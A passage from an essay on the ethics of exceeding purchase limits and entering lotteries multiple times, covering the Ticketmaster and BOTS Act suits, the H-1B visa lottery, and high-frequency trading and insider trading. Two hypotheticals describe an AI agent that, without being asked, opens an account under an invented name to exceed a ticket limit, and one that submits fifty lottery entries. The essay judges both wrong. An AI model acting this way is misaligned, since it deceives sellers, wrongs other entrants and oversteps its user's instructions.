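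Live Nation denies wrongdoing. In October it told the court that the Act exists to support ticket sellers and that the FTC should prosecute the brokers instead (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The company says Ticketmaster has spent more than $1 billion fighting touts since 2010. The FTC replied in November that Live Nation cannot escape the suit by blaming unnamed touts (Bolado, 2026, *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers*). Neither case has gone to trial.

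In one suit, a broker got past Ticketmaster's defences, while in the other, Ticketmaster let brokers get past them. Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid* reports that Live Nation's lawyers have used this apparent inconsistency, arguing that the Maryland ruling treats Ticketmaster as the victim. But both suits could be justified if the Act mainly protects fans. The purpose stated in its preamble, to ensure "equitable consumer access to tickets", supports this view. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped write the Act, says it covers ticket platforms that knowingly enable touts, according to Complete Music Update's *BOTS Act definitely applies to Ticketmaster in FTC case* (2026).

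### Could Ticketmaster excuse the broker?

Suppose Key Investment Group is right that Ticketmaster knew about the accounts and allowed them. A person can waive only their own complaint, as Ana could when she released the restaurant manager from his promise to her. Ticketmaster could waive its complaint that the broker broke its terms, and may have done so by tolerating the broker for years. But it couldn't waive the complaints of others with an interest in the limit. The FTC says that artists set ticket limits so that more fans can buy, so the artist and the fans might still object.

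Ticketmaster and the artist could have dropped the limit, since no fan has a right to a concert with one. If the tour had announced that brokers could buy in bulk, fans who missed out might have been worse off, but the brokers would not have wronged them. Ticketmaster and the artist were still not entitled to keep the limit for most buyers while secretly exempting a few.

The fans would be in the same position Nadia would be in if Amazon had secretly let Sam ignore its rule. They would have a complaint against Ticketmaster for letting them believe that the limit applied to everyone, and another against the broker if it knew what they had been told.

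The broker's best argument is that a rule nobody enforces may no longer be a rule, as with basketball's ban on most contact. Key Investment Group says that all resellers use several accounts, and Ticketmaster had apparently allowed this since 2018, which matters if Ticketmaster is the one responsible for enforcing the rule.

But every basketball player knows what referees allow and can play accordingly. If the FTC is right, only brokers and Ticketmaster knew how loosely the ticket limit was enforced, while Ticketmaster told fans that the limit was strict. The FTC says that ordinary buyers keep to the limits. Some may do so only because the menu on the purchase page stops at six, and they may give up little by complying. The limit still binds them, though, and they can expect other buyers to obey it.

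Fans would have a much weaker complaint if everyone knew that anybody could open a dozen accounts and that Ticketmaster didn't mind, because the limit would then be a rule in name only. Some fans may have learned from the lawsuits how often brokers exceed limits, but the lawsuits also show that the authorities still take those limits seriously.

Ticketmaster's approval could reduce the broker's blame without removing the fans' complaint. If someone with authority at Ticketmaster told the broker its accounts were acceptable, the broker might honestly have believed it was doing nothing wrong. The alleged disguises count against this, since a buyer with permission has little reason to hide. The FTC also says that one of the broker's executives had signed a settlement with Washington State in 2018 about using software to get around Ticketmaster's controls.

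Live Nation warns that holding sellers liable could make things worse for fans. The Act applies only if a seller posts limits or rules and uses technology to enforce them, so a seller could avoid liability by having no limits. This is a serious objection to the FTC's approach, but fans may still have a complaint now. A limit that brokers ignore may also do little for fans, because it restrains only the buyers who obey it.

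### Resale at a markup

Public anger about ticket touts is largely about prices, but exceeding a purchase limit and reselling at a markup are separate acts. If the limit is six tickets per person, a fan who buys six, takes three friends and sells the other two for triple the price has kept to it. A fan who uses two accounts to buy twelve and passes on ten at cost has broken the limit without making any money.

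The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group made about $437 a ticket on the Taylor Swift concert, before its other costs, but only about $14 a ticket on the Bruce Springsteen concert. The markup did much more harm to Swift fans, but the Springsteen purchase took more than five times as many tickets from other buyers. Across 3,261 performances, the company allegedly resold tickets for an average of 12% more than it had paid.

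Many economists defend resale. They argue that a ticket priced far below what people would pay goes to whoever is quick or lucky, while resale lets it reach someone who wants it more. They also argue that the buyer and the reseller both gain, since each chooses to trade. The Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw made this case in *The New York Times* in 2016, after gladly paying a reseller $2,500 for a ticket to *Hamilton*. Resale also helps people who cannot plan months ahead or who fall ill and need to sell. It doesn't always raise the price. Senator Jerry Moran, a supporter of the BOTS Act, told the 2016 hearing that StubHub, a resale site, estimated that half the tickets on its platform sold below face value.

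Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen tested this defence in "Resale and Rent-Seeking" (2014), using data on rock concerts. They estimated that resale increased the total value people got from the tickets by about 5%, by moving tickets to those who would pay more for them. But the costs of reselling and the extra effort people put into getting cheap tickets in the original sale offset about a third of that gain. They measured value by willingness to pay, so a rich casual listener outbidding a poor devoted fan counts as an improvement.

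An artist may deliberately charge less than the market price so that poorer fans can come. A reseller who buys those tickets takes the discount the artist meant for the fans. An artist who does not care about this could charge more. Aditya Bhave and Eric Budish studied concerts for which Ticketmaster had auctioned some of the best seats, and found that the auctions nearly eliminated resellers' potential profits. That money went to the performers, but fans still paid the higher price.

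The economic defence of resale, however strong, doesn't justify exceeding a purchase limit. It shows that trading tickets can do good, but a broker could do the same good with tickets bought openly in bulk or from fans who no longer wanted them. Assuming the allegations are true, Key Investment Group wronged the fans whom the limit protected, even if resale itself is harmless. If resale is harmful, people who resell tickets bought within the limit also do some of that harm, although they haven't broken that rule.

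### A family of eight

Grace wants to take her family of eight to a concert with a limit of six tickets per person. She asks her AI agent to get eight seats. The agent buys six through her account, then opens a second account under an invented name and buys two more.

This is most clearly wrong under the rules account. The agent broke the limit by pretending to be another person. Because the limit protects other buyers, breaking it wrongs them as well as the seller, even if those buyers never noticed the rule or wanted more than six tickets.

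The fair-play account gives the strongest complaint to a narrower group, the buyers who wanted more seats but kept to the limit. Another family of eight may have left two grandparents at home because of it. If Grace knew about the second account, she took advantage of that family's restraint without showing any herself. On fair-play grounds, she owed nothing to a couple who only ever wanted two seats.

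The consent account is less decisive. The other fans accepted that Grace might beat them to six tickets, but not that she might take eight. That gives them a complaint only if she needed their acceptance, which Mill would deny. The limit gives them a stronger complaint than a diner who merely loses to a faster agent, but that complaint then rests mostly on the rule rather than on consent.

The wrong is small compared with what the FTC accuses brokers of. At most two people lose a seat, and Grace's relatives will use every ticket. Still, wanting to sit with family doesn't give a buyer a better claim to the last two seats than the people who would otherwise have had them. The BOTS Act has no exception for families, and Key Investment Group says that under the FTC's reading, anyone who uses a second account violates the Act. But the agency's cases have been against businesses.

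If Grace's husband has his own account and buys the other two tickets, most of the objection disappears. Two real people have then bought eight tickets, fewer than their combined limit of twelve. Ticketmaster might still treat them as one buyer, because its policy allowed it to cancel orders that shared a billing address and together exceeded the limit. If the limit applies to each household, they have exceeded it just as Grace did alone.

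Grace asked only for eight seats, so she has an excuse if the agent never told her about the second account. Once she finds out, she should offer to return the two extra tickets or ask the seller for an exception. If the seller publicly offers extra tickets to any large family that asks, she can keep the two without wronging anyone. A private favour from customer service would not be enough, because the other family of eight would still have left the grandparents at home.

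## Multiple entries in a lottery: the H-1B visa

Grace's second account got her family two extra seats that two other people could have used. Extra entries in a lottery are harder to judge because they lower each rival's chance only slightly. Between 2020 and 2023, some workers had dozens of entries each in the lottery for the American H-1B visa, and government data show how this affected workers who had only one.

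### How one worker could have 83 entries

The H-1B visa lets American employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that need specialised knowledge and usually a degree. Congress has capped most new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's or higher degree from an American university. Demand is much higher, so each March US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery for the fiscal year that begins in October.

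Employers enter the lottery on behalf of the workers they want to hire. Before 2020, they had to prepare a full visa petition for every worker. Since then, they have submitted a short online registration, which at first cost $10, and prepared a petition only if the registration was selected. An employer could register each worker only once, but any number of employers could register the same worker. Because USCIS drew registrations rather than people, a worker with ten sponsors had ten chances.

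The largest number of registrations for one worker rose from 18 in 2020 to 41 in 2021 and 83 in 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security (2023). In the first draw of 2022, about 26% of workers with one registration won, compared with 97% of those with ten or more. If the department had picked the same number of people but entered each person once, everyone would have had a 30% chance. The extra registrations lowered the chances of the 307,483 workers with only one by about four percentage points, so about 12,000 more of them would have won if each person had been entered once.

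The total number of H-1B registrations reached 780,884 in 2023, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024). Under that rule, USCIS began drawing people instead of registrations with the lottery of March 2024.

| Lottery held in | Registrations | What USCIS drew |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 274,237 | Registrations |
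| 2021 | 308,613 | Registrations |
| 2022 | 483,927 | Registrations |
| 2023 | 780,884 | Registrations |
| 2024 | 470,342 | People |
| 2025 | 343,981 | People |
| 2026 | 211,600 | People, with better odds for higher wage levels |

The law firm Ogletree Deakins gives the USCIS totals for 2024 and 2025, and The Pioneer's *H-1B visa registrations drop 38.5% in FY 2027* quotes the agency's figure for 2026. The 2024 and 2025 totals leave out ineligible registrations, so the fall from 2023 was slightly smaller than it looks.

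After the change, few workers had more than one registration. In 2024, about 442,000 people had an average of 1.06 registrations each, and the average fell to 1.01 the next year (Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations*). The fee was still $10 in March 2024, so the new selection method probably caused much of the first fall. The later falls are harder to explain because USCIS raised the fee to $215 before the 2025 lottery, and by 2026 employers also had to pay $100,000 for most workers they hired from abroad.

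### Why a lottery can be fair

The philosopher John Broome explained in "Fairness" (1990) why it can be fair to allocate something important at random. He distinguishes a person's claim to a good, which is a duty owed to that person to provide it, from other reasons for giving it to them, such as the use they would make of it. In his account, fairness concerns only claims and requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength.

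Suppose two patients have equal claims to the only dose of a drug. Giving it to one satisfies their claims unequally. Throwing it away would treat them equally, but neither would get better. A lottery lets one patient have the drug while giving each an equal chance of getting it, and Broome regards that chance as a partial substitute for the drug.

One objection to a lottery is that the loser ends up with nothing, since a chance that fails doesn't treat an illness. David Wasserman made a version of this objection in "Let Them Eat Chances" (1996), where he doubted that chances are goods to share out at all. Broome accepts that a lottery is not perfectly fair, because one claim still goes unsatisfied, but he thinks it is fairer than simply choosing one of two people with equal claims.

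In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), the American political theorist Peter Stone argues that lotteries are valuable because they ignore reasons. His defense does not treat a chance as a good. When good reasons no longer distinguish between candidates, an official who still has to choose might be influenced by a bribe, a friendship or a prejudice. A lottery excludes these bad reasons, but it would exclude good ones too, so Stone recommends it only when good reasons cannot settle the choice.

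On Broome's account, 83 registrations for one worker are unfair because they give that worker a much better chance than rivals whose claims may be just as strong. A foreign worker may have no claim to an American visa, so applying his argument here requires the further premise that a government owes people the random draw it described when it invited them to enter.

On Stone's account, multiple registrations bring back a reason for choosing someone, namely how many employers registered them. This might be a good reason. A member of the public told the Department of Homeland Security that someone with several job offers is likely to be highly talented and should have better odds. The department replied that the number of registrations is not always an accurate guide to talent, since some industries and companies forbid candidates to accept more than one offer at a time.

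### Fifty entries among a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people enter a lottery for 100 prizes, with one entry each. Everyone has a 10% chance. Now suppose that one of them, Max, enters 50 times. There are then 999 + 50 = 1,049 entries, and the chance of winning with any one of them is

100 / 1,049 ≈ 9.5%.

That is the new chance for each of the other 999 people. If nothing limits how often a person can win, Max can expect 50 × 0.0953 ≈ 4.8 prizes. The probability that all 50 of his entries lose is

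(949/1,049) × (948/1,048) × … × (900/1,000) ≈ 0.6%,

so he is over 99% likely to win at least one.

If the organiser allows each person only one prize and redraws the rest, the other entrants share about 99 prizes and each one's chance rises to 9.9%, but Max is still almost certain to win. The old H-1B lottery was closer to this version, because nobody needs two visas and USCIS could hold another draw if too few winning registrations led to petitions. The second draw came too late for some workers already in the United States who could not stay until it was held.

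Even without a cap on wins, Max reduces each rival's chance by only about half a percentage point, so a particular rival would lose a prize because of him about once in 210 such lotteries. But the size of the loss is a poor test of whether he wrongs anyone. If 49 more people had entered honestly, there would also have been 1,049 entries and everyone's chance would also have fallen to 9.5%, yet those newcomers would have wronged nobody.

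Or suppose Max enters 50 times and the organiser happens to add five prizes. The others are back to a 10% chance, so they are no worse off than in the original lottery. They could still object that Max is almost certain to win a prize in a contest that was supposed to treat them all alike.

Their complaint is therefore about unequal chances. If the organiser promised one entry per person, Max breaks a rule that protects each of the other 999, as a per-person ticket limit protects fans. He wrongs each of them, though only slightly. In a charity raffle that sells people as many tickets as they like, buying 50 tickets wrongs nobody, because the organiser never promised each person an equal chance.

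Multiple entries also put pressure on people who would rather enter once. If all 1,000 people entered 50 times, each would have the same chance as if everyone had entered once, but would have to fill in fifty times as many forms. If one person entered only once while the others entered 50 times, that person's chance would be 100/49,951, or about 0.2%.

### Counting people instead of entries

In 2004, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied online auctions in which a bidder can pretend to be several people. They call a mechanism false-name-proof if nobody can do better by using several identities than by taking part honestly under one, whatever the other participants do.

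An auction of a single item meets this condition if the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder cannot lower the price by adding a second bid under a false name, and may raise it. Yokoo and colleagues showed that some auctions in which people bid on combinations of items do not meet the condition. A lottery that counts entries does not meet it either, because every extra entry improves the entrant's odds.

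A fee for each entry discourages extra ones, but it may have to be high. Suppose each H-1B registration has an independent 25% chance of selection. A second one raises the worker's chance to about 44%. At $10, it is worth buying for anyone who values the visa at more than about $53, and at $215 for anyone who values it at more than about $1,150. The tenth registration adds less than two percentage points, so at $215 it is worth buying only if the visa is worth about $11,500 or more, which it may well be. Every honest employer also has to pay the fee.

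The alternative is to check who the entrants are. In "The Sybil Attack" (2002), John Douceur showed that in a computer network without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having nearly equal computing resources.

The H-1B lottery was unusual because the workers appeared under their own names. If one party used multiple identities, those identities were the sponsoring employers. Since the 2024 reform, the lottery has entered each worker only once, identified by passport, so the government does not need to find out whether one party is behind several employers. If a worker is selected, every employer that registered them may file a petition. A second job offer can still give the worker a choice of employer, but it no longer improves the odds.

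Governments act somewhat like Douceur's central authority when they issue passports, but some honest workers don't have a passport. The department's original proposal made no exception for stateless people, because someone could have registered once as stateless and again with a passport. Few people were at risk of exclusion. Between 2010 and 2022, the United States issued 89 of nearly two million H-1B visas to people listed as having no nationality. After objections on behalf of refugees and stateless people, the department agreed to accept other travel documents valid for entering the country.

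The department refused to accept driving licences and other identity cards, since one person may have several. It also rejected a suggestion to collect photographs or other biometric data before registration, which would have burdened workers overseas in particular. Workers with two passports may use only one, and those who change their name or renew their passport after registering may have to explain why their details no longer match.

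Two years after adopting a rule meant to give everyone the same chance, the Department of Homeland Security deliberately made the chances unequal. Its *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), first applied in March 2026, enters each worker in the draw one to four times, depending on how the offered wage compares with pay for the same occupation in the same area. Each person can still take no more than one place. Only 17.7% of the winning registrations in 2026 were in the lowest of the four wage levels.

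A worker with four official entries does not wrong a worker with one, because the rules openly give them different odds. The policy itself may still be unfair. In Broome's terms, a higher wage might be a reason to admit someone without giving that person a stronger claim to a visa. Stone could accept the weights if pay is a good reason for choosing a worker, but not if pay mostly reflects age or an employer's wealth.

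The weights also create a new way to cheat. An employer could state an inflated wage, or name a work location where the same salary counts as a higher level, and then change the details after winning. USCIS can refuse or revoke a petition for this, according to Mondaq's *FY 2027 H-1B Lottery*. Another proposal, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would make money matter even more by charging employers $103,265 for every petition under the cap.

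### When the wording allows it

Under the old system, some multiple registrations were clearly legitimate. If three unrelated companies had each made Elena a real job offer, the rules allowed all three to register her. Other registrations were fraudulent, such as those from a company that certified a job offer it did not intend to honour.

The department said that thirteen companies might be working together and that their job offers might not be genuine, but it did not say that it had proved this. In 2022, each company registered between 526 and 563 workers, nearly all of whom other companies in the group had registered too. The thirteen won 2,510 times but filed only 107 petitions. Multiple wins by the same worker could explain some of this gap, since a worker who wins through three employers needs only one job. But if the companies' lists were almost the same, the group had about 600 workers,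 nearly all of whom would have won at least once, so one petition for each winner would still have made several hundred.

The lottery rules left a loophole between honest offers and fraud. Suppose Victor wanted to work for one company but asked three friends who ran other companies to register him too. Each friend would have employed him if necessary, though none expected to. In 2020 and 2021, the rules did not clearly forbid this. Before the 2022 lottery, the department made employers certify that they had not worked with anyone else "to unfairly increase chances of selection". This closed the loophole, because Victor's friends would have had to sign a false statement to register him.

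Victor could defend what he did before 2022 by appealing to the published rules. People need to know what is allowed, and it is hard to follow a rule that depends on guessing what officials intended. The statute also seemed to support him. In *Liu v. Mayorkas* (2022), a federal court upheld the old system and pointed out that the statute accounts for some workers having more than one approved petition.

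However, someone can follow a rule's wording and still defeat its purpose. In 1928, Evelyn Gregory created a company, used it to pass shares to herself under a US tax rule for corporate reorganisations, and dissolved it within days. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Judge Learned Hand wrote that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. He still ruled against Gregory, because Congress had not meant the reorganisation rule to cover a transaction like hers, and the Supreme Court agreed. Victor's three extra registrations similarly had the form of job offers, but their only real function was to improve his odds.

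If a rule exists to protect the other entrants, knowingly getting round it deprives them of the same protection as breaking it, so they have much the same complaint. This argument holds only if the rule's purpose is clear enough for an ordinary entrant to recognise. A sweepstake rule of "one entry per email address" is plainly meant to limit each person to one entry, so someone who creates fifty addresses cannot use the wording as an excuse. The purpose of the H-1B rules was less clear. The department introduced registration mainly to save employers and officials paperwork, and it had never promised one chance per worker.

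The department had known about the gap from the beginning, which might also seem to matter. In *Comment on 'Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking To File H-1B Petitions'*, North (2018), a critic of the visa programme, warned that firms would collude. He imagined five firms that each want 20 workers when one registration in five wins. If they registered their workers separately, each firm would get about four. North thought that if they pooled their lists and each registered all 100 people, they could trade the winners and each get about as many as they wanted. That estimate is a little too high, since some workers would win more than once. At the same odds, about 67 of the 100 would win at least once, compared with 20 without collusion.

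Other people asked the government to check passport numbers so that several employers could not register the same worker. The Department of Homeland Security declined to prohibit such registrations in its 2019 rule. It relied on employers' declarations and the threat of investigation to deter frivolous ones.

The department had therefore openly accepted that a worker like Elena might have several chances. Her rivals could complain that the department had designed a poor lottery, but not that she had wronged them. It had not accepted sham offers, and predicting that some people will cheat does not give them permission to. The department's answer did not clearly cover Victor.

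Whether a rule-maker foresaw a plan matters mainly as evidence of what the rule allows, and rivals can rely on that evidence only if it is public. If officials had privately decided to tolerate plans like Victor's, that would have helped him no more than Ticketmaster's alleged private tolerance helped brokers. Novelty would not have excused him either, if nobody had foreseen such plans. The baseball umpire in 1887 had never seen a runner use that trick, but could still tell what the rule against interference was for.

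Victor probably wronged some of his rivals, though less clearly than he would have after 2022. The rivals with the strongest complaint are those who could have found extra sponsors the same way but thought it unfair. On the fair-play account, their restraint helped keep Victor's odds high, and he did not show the same restraint. The consent account does little to excuse him, since someone who needs an H-1B visa to stay in the country with their employer cannot easily refuse to enter the lottery.

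### An agent that enters fifty times

The H-1B lottery is now fairly well protected against multiple entries, because an AI agent cannot give its user a second valid passport. Many smaller draws, such as those for limited-edition shoes or free event tickets, have much weaker checks. Where entry is free and nobody verifies identities, an agent could probably submit fifty entries in less than an hour for a few dollars at most, while a person entering by hand might give up after five.

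The user may not have asked for this. Someone who tells an agent to get them the best possible chance of a pair of shoes might have meant a reminder to enter on time. If the user discovers the extra entries before the draw, they should withdraw them. If they find out only after winning, a prize won by one of the 49 extra entries should go back to the organiser for another draw. If the user's own single entry won, they can keep the prize, because that entry had no better chance than anyone else's.

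## Speed and information in financial markets

Unlike a lottery, a stock exchange rewards speed. Trading firms can legally spend large sums to be a few millionths of a second faster than one another, but people can go to prison for trading on some kinds of inside information, however slowly they act. Speed and information both help a trader get ahead of other buyers, so treating them this differently needs a justification, which may also apply to an AI agent that books restaurant tables.

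### How a fast trader profits from a stale price

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Some of them are market makers, which offer to both buy and sell the same share all day at slightly different prices. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a London company's shares at £9.99 and sell them at £10.01. The 2p gap, called the spread, is the maker's reward for always being ready to trade. Now suppose share prices jump in Chicago, and everyone watching can tell that the London shares must be worth £10.05.

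1. The maker's offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 is now out of date, or stale, so the maker sends the exchange a message to cancel it.
2. Nine other fast firms have seen the same news, and each sends an order to buy at £10.01.
3. The exchange deals with the ten messages one at a time, in the order in which they arrive.
4. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. If an order arrives first, that firm gets the shares for 4p less than they are worth and gains £40, which the maker loses.

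Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping. If all ten firms are equally fast, the maker loses the race nine times in ten, at an average cost of £36 per jump. It recovers the money by widening the spread, so investors who took no part in the race pay for it. If there is one such jump for every hundred ordinary trades of the same size, the maker has to earn an extra 36p on each of those trades.

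Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two products that track the same index of 500 large American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute but hardly at all over a millisecond, so one is briefly cheap compared with the other. The median opportunity to profit from this difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms had spent heavily to get faster, including about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area that saved roughly three milliseconds. Yet the median profit per unit traded had hardly changed, and Budish and colleagues estimated the total profit available from this one pair of products at about $75 million a year.

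Competition did not shrink this profit, as it normally would, because the profit comes from the exchange handling messages one at a time. One firm's message has to be first, and a lead of a microsecond (a millionth of a second) is worth as much as a lead of a second, so each firm must keep spending to keep up with the others.

### What the races cost

Most market data show only completed trades, so they omit failed attempts. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for 43 trading days in autumn 2015. These 2.2 billion messages include notices to firms that they had been too late. The paper counts a race whenever at least two participants went for the same price at almost the same moment and at least one succeeded and one failed.

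The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, because of small random delays in the exchange's equipment. Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but more than a fifth of all trading took place in races.

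Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races between fast traders act like a tax of about half a basis point, or 50p on every £10,000 traded. They say ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about it. Large investors trade much more, and eliminating the races would cut their trading costs by about 17%. That estimate ranges from 7% to 42%, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Across the world's stock markets, the races are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, but that figure applies London's rate to exchanges that work differently.

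Even so, it is hard to find anyone the winner of a race has wronged. The market maker posts its prices to make money and knows that others will try to snipe them. The losing snipers were trying to do the same thing to the maker. Investors pay a little more, but the winner has not deceived them or broken a promise to them. The better objection is that the race is wasteful, but that is a complaint about how the exchange runs its market. Heath justified harmful competition by its benefits to outsiders, and here the outsiders pay for cables and engineers whose only purpose is to let one firm react a few microseconds before another.

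### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges should hold frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive in, say, a tenth of a second and treats them as simultaneous. It finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands, and all trades in the batch happen at that price. In the London example, the maker's cancellation would almost always arrive before the batch closed. Even if the maker did nothing, the nine other firms would have to outbid one another, pushing the price to about £10.05. A lead of ten microseconds would help only if the news came at the very end of the interval, which would happen about one time in 10,000.

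Batching also has drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that all traders have to wait until the batch clears, even those for whom waiting is expensive, and that they don't know beforehand whether their orders will go through. A delay of a tenth of a second may burden a firm that needs to trade in several markets at once, though not a pension fund. Another approach is to sell the right to go first, which *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines on blockchain trading platforms. Traders then spend money on bids instead of cables, but those with the most money still go first.

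Several European exchanges run batch auctions alongside ordinary trading. These auctions grew after the European Union capped some kinds of private trading, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), so their popularity isn't evidence that investors were trying to escape snipers. The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to correct some stale prices before a sniper can reach them. In 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities tried to stop IEX from opening an options exchange with a similar delay. It had argued that letting the exchange cancel some firms' offers on their behalf would hurt investors and favour selected market makers. A federal appeals court ruled against Citadel and accepted the regulator's finding that latency arbitrage is a real problem in options trading, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel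 Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026).

### The defence of fast traders

High-frequency firms reply that they make trading cheaper. A market maker that can change its prices quickly runs less risk, so it can offer a narrower spread. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) tests this by separating fast traders who supply liquidity, by posting offers for others to accept, from those who demand it, by accepting other people's offers. Public data don't identify either group, so the researchers trained a statistical model on Nasdaq records from 2009 that did, and then applied it to 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023.

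Where liquidity-supplying fast trading was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation, spreads were 28% lower. A one-standard-deviation increase in liquidity-demanding fast trading went with 38% higher spreads. Ibikunle and colleagues warn against treating these figures as precise causal effects, since market conditions also influence how much fast firms trade. But the pattern was stable for fourteen years and suggests the defence is right about market making and wrong about sniping. A regulator can't simply ban the snipers, because the same firms do both. In London, the six leading firms did about 80% of the buying and selling against posted offers in races, and had also posted about 42% of those offers. Batch auctions would let these firms keep making markets without the race.

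A booking agent has no such defence, since it doesn't supply any tables.

### A loophole worth three billionths of a second

Traders also argue with exchanges over rules, as Mosaic Finance, a French firm, did with Eurex, Europe's biggest derivatives exchange. Eurex limited each connection to 30,000 frames (standard units of network data) a second. Mosaic says that rivals sent millions of fragments a second that were too incomplete to count as frames. When news arrived, a rival could turn the latest fragment into the start of a real order and gain 3.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Mosaic tried the technique for ten sessions in 2024, and its order arrived first in 28% of attempts, up from 7%, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Eurex replied that it had found no abuse and that the limit didn't cover such fragments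 because they weren't frames.

If Mosaic has described the technique correctly, it was a loophole. Whether using it wronged Mosaic depends on the purpose of the limit on messages. The limit looks like a rule to protect the exchange's network, so breaking it would not by itself give rivals a complaint. But the test shows that Mosaic could have used the technique, and if Mosaic held back because it believed the rules forbade it, Mosaic has a complaint under the fair-play account against the firms that used it.

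A court in Wiesbaden did not decide that question. It ruled in December 2024 that Mosaic could not force the exchange's supervisor to act, because under German law the supervisor owes duties to the public, not to individual firms. Eurex then replaced the frame limit with a packet limit from April 20, 2026. The new limit also covers fragments and forbids traffic designed to get around it "in any manner". Traders told Global Trading that this was in effect a ban, while Eurex said it was only clarifying how it enforces its limits (*Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*).

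### Whom does an insider trader wrong?

Suppose a lawyer is working on a secret takeover that will double a company's share price. The lawyer buys some of the shares on the exchange, and the seller happens to be a retired teacher who had already decided to sell that day. The teacher gets the market price, which is about what any other buyer would have paid, so it is hard to say how, if at all, the lawyer has harmed the teacher. The American legal scholar Henry Manne argued in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) that such trading should be legal, partly because it moves prices towards what shares are really worth.

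In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that a lawyer had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using their confidential information for himself. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm advising Grand Metropolitan, a British company, on a planned bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options, and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. An older theory already covered directors and other insiders who trade in their own company's shares, because they owe a duty to its shareholders. O'Hagan owed no such duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, so the Court relied on the misappropriation theory, under which insider trading resembles embezzlement.

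The theory explains why O'Hagan was dishonest, but it treats the law firm and its client as his victims. The Court accepted that if he had told them both that he was going to trade, he would not have deceived them and so would not have broken this rule, although he might have broken others. Telling them would not have helped the people who sold him their shares.

The law professor Victor Brudney had focused on those people in "Insiders, Outsiders, and Informational Advantages Under the Federal Securities Laws" (1979). He argued that it is wrong to use an advantage that other traders cannot lawfully overcome, however hard they work. An analyst who counts the cars outside a chain's shops has an advantage that others could match by counting them too, but the teacher had no lawful way to get a copy of the takeover plan. The Supreme Court drew on Brudney when it explained why conduct like O'Hagan's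 harms investors, whose disadvantage comes "from contrivance, not luck".

Brudney's theory seems to forbid too much. Before announcing its bid, Grand Metropolitan could have bought some Pillsbury shares itself, and the sellers would have had no lawful way to discover the plan. A developer who quietly buys up farms for a new town has a similar advantage. Most people would allow this, at least within limits, because the buyer made the plan and is entitled to act on it. So it matters whose information it is, as the misappropriation theory holds. But Brudney's theory can explain why the teacher might feel cheated, which the misappropriation theory can't.

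Luck is a problem for both theories. In 1981 Barry Switzer, an American football coach, was sunbathing at an athletics meeting when he overheard a company director discussing a possible sale of the company. He bought shares and made a profit. A court ruled in his favour in 1984 because the director had not passed on the information for personal gain. Switzer had not stolen the information, but no rival could have found it by working harder.

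### A feed of the president's posts

Speed and information are difficult to separate in a dispute that began in August 2026. Trump Media, which runs the social network Truth Social, started selling trading firms a fast feed of posts by President Trump and other prominent users for up to $100,000 a month. Trump is a major shareholder, and his posts often move markets. In NPR's *For sale* (2026), Renée Jones, a former senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that selling special access to the posts misappropriates information and breaches the president's duty of trust. The company answered that the feed is only the fastest way to receive public data. San Francisco has since sued, according to Novaknown's *Trump’s Company Sells Fast Traders a Head Start on His Official Posts* (2026).

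Asianet Newsable's *DJT Stock Rises Premarket* reported that the company's interim chief executive put the advantage at 50 milliseconds. That is too short for a person to notice, but it is at least 5,000 times the usual winning margin in the London races. If the posts are already public when the feed delivers them, subscribers are buying speed, as firms do when they lease a faster cable. If subscribers get the posts first, they are buying information, and the issue under the misappropriation theory is whether the president was entitled to sell it. Brudney asks whether other traders can lawfully catch up. They can if they pay $100,000 a month, but few ordinary investors can afford that, and a theory about lawful access does little to address price.

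### Silence at Rhodes and New Orleans

People argued about what a trader may keep quiet long before there were stock exchanges. In *On Duties* (44 BC), the Roman statesman Cicero imagines an honest merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine. He has seen other grain ships on their way, but the Rhodians don't know about them, and he will get a high price if he says nothing. Cicero reports a disagreement between two Stoic philosophers. Diogenes of Babylon thinks the merchant must tell the truth about his own grain but need not volunteer everything that would help the buyers. His pupil Antipater thinks people owe one another more than that, so the merchant should speak. Cicero agrees with Antipater, because the merchant would profit by hiding something the buyers would want to know.

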